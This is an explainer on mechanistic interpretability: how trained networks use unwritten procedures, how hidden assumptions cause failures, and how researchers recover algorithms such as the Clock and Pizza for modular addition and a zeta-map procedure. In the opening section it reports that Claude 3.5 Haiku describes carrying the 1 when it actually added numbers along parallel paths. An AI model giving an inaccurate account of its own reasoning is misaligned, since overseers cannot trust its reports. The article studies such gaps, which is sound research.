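# Whether AI systems learn procedures their designers do not understand, and how hidden false assumptions in them can be found

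## What it means for a trained system to use a procedure nobody wrote

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers. Programmers write the arithmetic that combines these numbers with an input, such as an image or a sentence, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers. Nearly all prominent AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, contain neural networks. A network can be very good at a task even though the people who built it cannot describe the steps that lead from input to answer. This raises the question of how often networks use procedures that are unknown to their makers, or to people in general. The question matters in practice because a procedure may give right answers only because some condition happens to hold, and people who do not know the procedure will probably not know about the condition until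 it fails.

### From training to a learned procedure

The designers of a network make three main choices. They choose an architecture, which sets how many layers of simple units (neurons) the network has and which units feed into which. They choose data, often examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want. And they choose a measure of error, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the ones in the data. For a language model, the data is text, and the error is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text.

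An algorithm called the optimiser then trains the network. It usually starts from random weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. It runs some examples through the network, measures the error, uses calculus to work out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats the process with more examples. The error falls over many thousands of rounds, and nobody tells the optimiser how to do the task. The result is a learned procedure, the sequence of steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training in the same way, with people designing the rules and the particular behaviours emerging. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener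 sets the conditions but cannot dictate the exact structure.

Designers can print every weight in a network and record its activations, the intermediate values it computes on a particular input, and still not know what procedure it uses. Consider a single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Anyone can compute its output for any input, but recognizing the procedure takes a further step. When the inputs are always 0 or 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes a logical AND. The procedure can go wrong outside those conditions, since inputs of 2 and 0 also produce 1. Recognizing the procedure takes a few seconds when there are only three numbers to examine, but it is much harder in a large model, which has billions of weights and in which each neuron feeds thousands of others.

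Knowing a procedure means being able to state its steps in a form that a person can follow, and to predict from them what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. A person who has only the weights can do neither. In the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, Leo Gao and colleagues write that weights and activations cannot be understood directly, because neurons respond in patterns that match no human concept. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an older comparison by Elhage and colleagues, who liken interpreting a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because somebody wrote the compiled program's source code, whereas a network never had any.

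The procedures discussed so far are held in a model's weights. An AI system can also write out a new algorithm as code, or a new theorem with its proof. Readers may find the steps long or strange, but they can go through each line, run the program, or pass the proof to a proof checker. The computation that produced the text remains hidden, and a model's own explanation of it is unreliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When a user asks how it got the answer, its reply describes the standard method of carrying the 1.

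### Four grades of not understanding

"Nobody understands how it works" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

| Grade | What is true of the procedure | What it takes to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unwritten | Nobody wrote it; training produced it | Only the fact of training |
| 2. Unknown to its designers | The designers could not have described it when training ended | A later analysis that recovers it, and some record of what the designers expected |
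| 3. New | No person knew it before | A recovered procedure, and a search of what people already knew |
| 4. Resistant | It remains unexplained after serious effort | Competent attempts that failed, as of some date |

Almost every trained network uses a procedure nobody wrote, and often the procedure is ordinary. OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and studied how one of them closes a quotation. In Python, a quotation must end with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The model learned the procedure a programmer would have written, which is to detect the kind of mark that opened the text, carry that information forward and reproduce the mark at the end.

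The claim that a procedure was unknown to its designers is stronger than the claim that nobody wrote it, and the best support for it is a prediction that failed. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan ahead when writing rhyming verse. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. But candidate rhymes were already active inside the model before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed one of them, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Their recorded wrong guess is better evidence than a later statement that they had no idea. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites networks that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) as a case that researchers understood only in retrospect.

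Poets already plan rhymes. A procedure is new only if no person has known it before, which is hard to establish because somebody in another field may have known it. Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems represent things unknown to people. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, likewise suggest that as models surpass human abilities, their representations may become more abstract and less intuitive to people. These possibilities are reasons to look for new procedures, but they are not examples of them.

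Whether a procedure resists analysis depends on the effort and tools applied to it, so any claim that it does should say when it was made. An unexplained procedure may be new or may already be in a textbook, and nobody can tell which until it is explained. Two leading research groups have recently turned away from trying to explain whole networks. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. These decisions are only weak evidence that networks resist explanation, because a team can drop a long project when other work is more urgent. Lindsey's reasons include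 the present need to monitor models and investigate incidents.

### The tools for looking inside

Placing a network on this scale requires methods for recovering its procedures, and most of these methods start by identifying features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for example that a word is a French noun or that a picture contains a wheel. Researchers have often found single neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Many researchers therefore train a second model, a sparse dictionary, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large list. Cammarata, who helped find an early and famous example of superposition, now thinks the field misread it (*Neural Networks Are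 Already Clean*, 2026). From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting the two directions of each neuron separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know the steps of the network's procedure.

A circuit is the part of a network that computes a particular result from particular features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued early on, in *Zoom In*, that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in the weights by following the connections between neurons. The quotation circuit in OpenAI's model is one of the clearest examples. Two neurons turn the raw input into two signals, one for whether a quotation mark is present and one for its kind, and a later component locates the opening mark and copies its kind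 to the end of the input. OpenAI made the circuit easier to find by forcing most of the model's weights to zero during training, and models trained this way are far smaller than the leading ones. For ordinary large models, researchers often draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one input.

Probes are models that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's activations. If a probe can predict from a chess program's activations whether a player is in check, then the activations contain that information. But the program may not use it, and a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself. A probe also finds only what researchers train it to look for. Bereska and Gavves recount how researchers studying a network that had learned the board game Othello concluded that only a complex probe could recover the positions of the black and white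 pieces. Other researchers then found that a simple probe was enough if it classified pieces as the mover's own or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

To learn what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. One way is ablation, which means removing a part to see what stops working. OpenAI deleted everything except the quotation circuit and the model could still close quotations, so the circuit was sufficient. Deleting the circuit's few connections made the model fail, so they were also necessary. A crude removal can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing part. Researchers therefore often replace the part's value with an average, or with a value from another input, rather than with zero.

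In patching, a more selective method, researchers replace some activations with others and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Bereska and Gavves illustrate the usual steps with a pair of prompts about landmarks.

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris".
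3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but put in one saved activation from the Colosseum run.
4. Check the answer. If it changes to "Rome", that activation carries information about the location.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers swapped the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the model was using the Texas features to produce its answer, whereas a probe could have shown only that they were present.

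### Hidden assumptions

Suppose that people want a system to compute some function g, and training gives them a learned function f. A hidden assumption is a condition A, stated nowhere, such that f(x) = g(x) for every input x that satisfies A. In the dangerous case A holds almost always in training, so the optimiser has almost no reason to prefer a procedure that would also work without it. The error rate in use is then

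P(error) = P(A fails) × P(f is wrong, given that A fails),

where both probabilities refer to the inputs that the system meets in use. One restriction keeps the definition from being empty. A has to be a condition that someone could check on the input without already knowing where f goes wrong. Otherwise "the input is one that f gets right" would count as a hidden assumption of every system.

Suppose a company trains a network to read dates on invoices, and nearly all the invoices write the day before the month. The network learns to read the first number as the day unless that is impossible. This procedure assumes that the day comes first. American invoices put the month first, so the network will misread 03/04 but not 03/25, because there is no 25th month. Of the 365 dates in a year, 144 have a day no higher than 12. In 12 of those the day and the month are the same number, so the network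 misreads the other 132, or 36% of all dates. If one training invoice in 100,000 is American, the error rate on the training invoices is about 0.0004%. If the company then opens an American office and the share of American invoices rises to one in 50, the same network's error rate rises to 0.7%.

A network's training distribution is the range and frequency of the inputs it was trained on, and a distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones it receives in use. A network that performs worse after a shift has not necessarily learned the wrong thing. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with systems for detecting faked inputs, points out that shift degrades almost any model. A network that relies on a pattern that held only by accident in its training data fails more selectively, in cases where that pattern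 no longer holds.

Such an accident is a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this precisely by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in use it carries none. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that act on a camera image and an instruction. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with cue B, so a robot that ignores the instruction and follows the cue performs perfectly. Its hidden assumption is that the cue matches the instruction. A test can expose this assumption only if it breaks the training pairs, for example by giving instruction A with cue B.

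A network can rely on such a cue for a long time without harm. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve exactly and distinguishes three claims: a cue correlates with the answer in training, training selects a rule that follows the cue, and the rule then fails on new data. None of these guarantees the next. The same trained solution can be harmless on one new set of inputs and fail on another. The reliance also need not sit in one place where an inspector might find it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks trained on skewed data with ones trained on clean data and found that the shortcut's effect was spread through the whole network. Early layers mostly picked up the spurious feature, while later layers mostly lost the core one.

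The obvious safeguard is to test the system many times before using it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, so after n successes in a row we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to use it, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new operations. The paper applied the rule to published series that had recorded no cases of a certain serious injury, and the upper limits on the injury rate still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

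For a network that passes 10,000 tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The invoice reader would pass 10,000 tests on ordinary invoices about 96% of the time, and the bound would be correct for those invoices. In the company with the American office, the true error rate is 24 times the bound. A tester would need about 277,000 ordinary invoices, on average, to see a single error, but only about three American ones. A mechanistic estimate, which deduces performance from the weights instead of sampling inputs, would not require waiting for a failure, but it too has to assume something about which inputs will come.

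## Modular addition in small networks

One of the first learned procedures that researchers recovered in full was for a very small task, addition modulo p. Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. All the possible sums fit in a table with p rows and p columns. The network is trained on some of the cells and has to fill in the rest.

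### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and its attention layers move information between input symbols. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, with no digits or size, so it could learn how 8 behaves only from the equations that contained it.

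When a network was trained on half the table for division modulo 97, its accuracy on the training cells came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other cells barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to come close to 100%. For most of that time the network had in effect memorised its examples, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that it would never do anything else. Power and colleagues called the late jump in accuracy "grokking". They also plotted some of the trained weights and saw that the points often lay in a circle, but they did not work out how the network used it.

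### The algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does modular addition. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons to add modulo p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them (epochs) its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. From its weights, they concluded that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle. In the steps below, w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is a frequency, the number of times the points go round the circle as one counts from 0 to p.

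1. The embedding, a table of weights that gives each input symbol its own list of numbers, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine them with two identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is a point whose angle is the sum of the two original angles.
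3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results. The sum is the score for c, and the answer with the highest score wins.

The procedure works because cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum, 1, when a+b−c is a multiple of p, which means c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step for the wrap-around, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

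To add 8 and 7 on a 12-hour clock at frequency 1, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, and 7 is at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The identities give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine of the sum and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for its sine, which is the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, but 2 and 4 get 0.87, so a little noise in the network could produce a wrong answer. Adding a second frequency, such as 5, helps because each hour is then 150°, which puts 2 and 4 far from 3.

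| Answer c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the network that adds modulo 113, frequency 1 alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and the numbers on either side of it 0.998. The network instead used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

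### The evidence for it

The first clue was that values throughout the network repeated at regular intervals as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that only six of 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies. The values that the neurons supplied to these patterns closely matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), as step 2 predicts. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair of inputs).

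Nanda and colleagues then used ablation to check that the network relies on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the scores made the error much larger. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that those frequencies were leftover noise and not a second method. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output raised the error to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 expected from a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability.

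Knowing the five frequencies also let the researchers trace how the procedure had formed. They measured the network's error when it kept only these frequencies, and its error on the training pairs when these frequencies were removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its answers on the training pairs depended increasingly on them, while its ordinary training and test errors stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution faded. The general procedure had therefore been forming for about 8,000 epochs without visibly affecting the test score.

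These measures could not have served as a warning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

They attribute the jump to weight decay, a training rule that steadily pushes all weights towards zero. The circle procedure needs smaller weights than memorised answers do, so once it works, weight decay favours it. The survey describes a similar theory of two competing solutions, which correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise. Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues did not use it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules,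 and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

Other networks use the same kind of representation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a few dominant frequencies in a transformer and in two simpler networks without attention, all trained to add modulo 97. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication, where earlier researchers had found no such simple pattern. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if one writes each number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* therefore looks for frequencies in the exponents rather than in the numbers themselves.

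No designer chose the circle procedure, but researchers later recovered it and tested it by intervention. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes that in this whole line of work the solution was already well known, and the identities in step 2 are standard school trigonometry. Knowing the mathematics must have made the procedure much easier to recognise. The task is also small enough that anyone can test all 12,769 inputs and find every error, yet the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Language models are far larger and may add differently. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 mechanism for many kinds of sum.

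### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure the Clock and showed that a small change to the network can lead it to learn a different one. Step 2 of the Clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which an ordinary attention layer can do because the strength of its connections depends on the input. When Zhong and colleagues held those strengths constant, the network could only add the two points together before passing them to the neurons, but it still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

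Adding two points gives the point midway between them, apart from a factor of two. On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 225°. The midpoint of 9 and 6 is in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is on the opposite side, at 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 on the clock has its midpoint on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices. The two halves of a line have to count as the same, which requires an absolute value. Neurons that compute max(0, x) can easily produce one, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

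At a single frequency, the scores for an answer c are:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the clock face, it is 0.97 for 8 and 7, 0.71 for 9 and 6, and 0.26 for 10 and 5. It is zero for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Opposite pairs all have the centre as their midpoint, so a single circle cannot separate them.

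A single Pizza circle therefore has a hidden assumption, that a and b are not nearly opposite each other. This assumption can be derived from the formula before any error is observed. Zhong and colleagues confirmed it by reducing the network to one circle, which made its accuracy fall to zero at particular values of a − b. One circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles together for 91.4%. Numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency are usually not opposite at another, so other circles can supply the answer where one fails, and the complete network made no errors. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in a single circle's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

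To see what decides between the two, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set at various levels between constant and ordinary. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock. Some networks may have combined the two. Many fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. A perfect score on a fully understood task is therefore weak evidence of which procedure a network has learned.

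### Attempts at a single account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. Similarly, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every set.

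The researchers first expected networks to use exact remainders whenever p could be split into factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that did not, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the theory to sets of numbers that are only approximately equivalent. The looser theory covers many more networks, though it also says less about what any one of them does. It does predict that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of p, and their experiments agree. (Whether the account extends to other kinds of group multiplication is disputed.)

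In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, some of the same researchers go further and claim that the Clock does not occur naturally at all (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They reexamined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. For the neurons at one frequency, the incoming values lay almost entirely on a flat disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that the networks with constant attention were very similar to those with ordinary attention.

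This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in nearly the same way, but not that they are the same throughout. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves rate the difference between the two designs as "very strong" on one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to tell the algorithms apart. They also found a few neurons in the ordinary networks that carried the Clock's own term. Part of the disagreement may come from examining different parts of the network. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, while the later work mostly examined their inputs, and the max(0, x) step in between can itself create products of sines and cosines.

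Two studies examine how training arrives at these frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in simple networks without attention, each neuron ends up with a single frequency and gives a noisy signal. The neurons' waves are evenly shifted relative to each other, so the noise cancels out much as it does in a majority vote. They also proved, for a simplified version of training, that frequencies compete inside each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned wins, so the random initial weights determine which frequencies a network will use. Training need not find sines and cosines just because they can do the job, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why it does, using the statistics of the training data.

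*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for what different networks have in common instead of comparing their wiring. The method searches the activations for directions that vary with the input and affect the output, and keeps the most important ones as the "core". It then uses ablation to test whether the core is sufficient and necessary for the task, as OpenAI did with the quotation circuit.

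Schiffman trained three transformers to add modulo 53. Before grokking, the cores passed neither test. Around epoch 800, when test accuracy jumped, each network had a small core that passed both. Schiffman then fitted a simple linear rule to what adding 1 does inside the core, and the rule was a set of rotations. Nanda and colleagues had to suspect sines and cosines before they could test for them, whereas Schiffman found the rotations without specifying them in advance. The three networks rotated at different frequencies. The result does not settle the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza, because both should produce rotations and Schiffman did not test them against each other.

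With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the networks came close to using all 26 possible frequencies. This penalty on large weights can make a procedure more complicated because it depends on the squares of the weights. If one wave of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, then 26 waves of strength 1/26 have the same total strength but incur a total penalty of only 1/26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact, so the best time to examine such a network may be just after it has generalised. By the same reasoning, grokking should come sooner when weight decay is stronger or p is larger, and experiments confirmed this. For p = 17 and below, the networks did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

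Schiffman also applied the method to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controlled whether a verb agreed with its subject, and reversing it made GPT-2 Medium write "all men is created equal". A harder task, working out which of two people receives something, depended on more than one place in the network. A core at the final word was enough to produce the right name, but removing it left the ability largely intact. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman removed cores at two places. A researcher also has to specify the task and the relevant outputs in advance, so the method can explain behaviours that someone has already noticed but will not reveal unsuspected ones by itself.

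## Other small networks: new algorithms found and networks still unexplained

The circle procedure for modular addition uses school trigonometry, so nobody learned a new way to add from it. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) studied a network that had learned a more advanced operation, the zeta map. Mathematicians already had several ways to compute it, and the researchers looked for another in the network.

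### A procedure for the zeta map

The zeta map works on Dyck paths. A Dyck path is a sequence of equal numbers of up steps and down steps that never drops below its starting level. If 1 means up and 0 means down, 11100100 is a Dyck path of eight steps. The level after each step is the number of up steps so far minus the number of down steps.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
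| Step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The map turns every Dyck path into another of the same length, and different paths always give different results. It is important in combinatorics because it explains why two formulas, which Haglund and Haiman discovered independently, produce the same numbers. One known method starts from the level just before each up step, which in the example gives the list 0, 1, 2, 1. It goes through this list from right to left once for each k from 3 down to 0, writing a 0 for every k and a 1 for every k − 1. The four passes write 1, 101, 001 and 0, so the result is 11010010. (Haglund's own version is the same path read backwards with the symbols swapped. The form used here is the one in the software that supplied the training data.)

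Huang and colleagues first trained transformers with four encoder and four decoder layers, which got over 99% of results right on paths of 22 to 32 steps. They then shrank the network to one encoder layer, which reads the path, and one decoder layer, which writes the result one symbol at a time. This smaller network had about 350,000 weights. It was trained on paths of 26 steps, of which there are 742,900, and its accuracy was still perfect or nearly perfect.

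The decoder's attention was the most useful clue because it shows which input positions the decoder uses for each symbol it writes. For the first symbol, the decoder used positions at the highest levels. For later symbols, its attention often moved from one down step to the next one on the right, which is one level lower. It did not attend to up steps, and accuracy hardly changed when the researchers blocked attention to them. The researchers also trained linear probes on the encoder's activations. The probes predicted a position's level with 84% accuracy, although nobody had given the network any levels.

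From these clues, the researchers wrote an explicit procedure, the "scaffolding map". It uses pointers that move along the path.

1. Find the peaks, which are the up steps with a down step immediately after them. Start at the level of the highest peak.
2. Collect the positions of all the pointers and of the peaks at the current level. Go through these positions from right to left and write down the step at each.
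3. Move each pointer that is on a down step one place to the right, and each pointer on an up step one place to the left. Remove a pointer if this takes it to a step of the other kind or off the path.
4. For each peak at the current level, put a new pointer on the down step to its right, and another on the step to its left if that is an up step.
5. Go down one level and repeat from step 2 until the whole result is written.

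| Level | Positions, right to left | Symbols written |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 | 7, 5, 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |

The symbols written at each level are the same as in the four passes of the older method. Huang and colleagues proved that this holds for paths of any length.

Their theorem shows that the scaffolding map is correct, not that the network uses it. The researchers describe the network as running a "fuzzy" version of the map, and cite the imperfect probes as one sign of this. The network also differs from the map at the up steps, which the map reads one by one and the decoder ignores. It remains unclear how the decoder works out where to write the corresponding symbols. The researchers also saw signs that small networks trained from different random starting weights can reach different solutions.

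The procedure is also less new than it appears. A pointer goes down exactly one level each time it moves, so the procedure reads every step once, at that step's own level. In effect, it sorts the steps by level from top to bottom, and from right to left within each level. Mathematicians had already studied "sweep maps", which also sort steps by level, and Huang and colleagues mention them among the earlier accounts of the zeta map, so at most the walk outwards from the peaks is original. The study is better evidence that people can find a correct procedure by inspecting a network than that the network had learned one new to mathematics.

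### Extracting programs automatically

Huang and colleagues had to translate what they saw into an algorithm by hand. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, had already automated the translation for some recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. Their system, MIPS, works in three stages:

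1. It trains a recurrent network to do the task.
2. It labels the hidden states with whole numbers, so that the network becomes a finite state machine. This is a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input.
3. It searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and writes the formula as Python code.

Suppose a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit, starting from the right. It only has to remember whether to carry a 1, so its hidden states could form two clusters, which are then labeled 0 and 1. The table then has eight rows, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. In a formula that fits the table, the output is the remainder when the sum of the digits and the carry is divided by 2, and the next carry is 1 if that sum is at least 2.

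Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 by writing programs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. Language models are much better programmers now, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest. But MIPS gets its program from the network that does the task, so the program can explain how that network works, which a program written by a language model does not.

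Researchers have since pursued the same aim with transformers. Discrete transformers are restricted to operations that convert easily into code, which makes them easier to read but unlike the transformers in general use. Other work decompiles transformers into RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations.

### AlgZoo and a network with ten weights

MIPS works only if the hidden states fall into separate groups. If the inputs can be any decimal numbers, the hidden state may vary continuously, and then no finite table can describe it. In January 2026, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection that includes networks of this kind, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find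 the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

For a sequence of n numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, such a network computes

hₜ₊₁ = max(0, A hₜ + b xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0,

scores = C hₙ.

The hidden state h has one entry for each of d neurons. Training sets the weights in A (d × d numbers), b (d numbers) and C (n × d numbers). The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 weights. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

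ARC set these ten weights by hand, using only 1 and −1, so that the answer is always right. One neuron ends up holding max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other max(0, x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The score for the first position is 2 − 0 = 2 and the score for the second is 0 − 2 = −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network is a slightly uneven version of this. ARC showed that the plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) divides into six wedges, and that in each wedge the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In four of the wedges, the network's answer is right even though a₀ and a₁ differ. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer switches from one position to the other. The network would be perfect in those two wedges only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

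As a result, the network switches its answer slightly to one side of the correct line. The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian, and the gap occurs at both ends, once for positive numbers and once for negative ones. ARC drew the inputs from a standard normal distribution, which is the same in every direction around the origin. The error rate is therefore the share of a full turn that the two gaps take up:

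2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This mechanistic estimate, deduced from the weights, is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. Counting errors would have taken tens of thousands of trials to reach similar precision.

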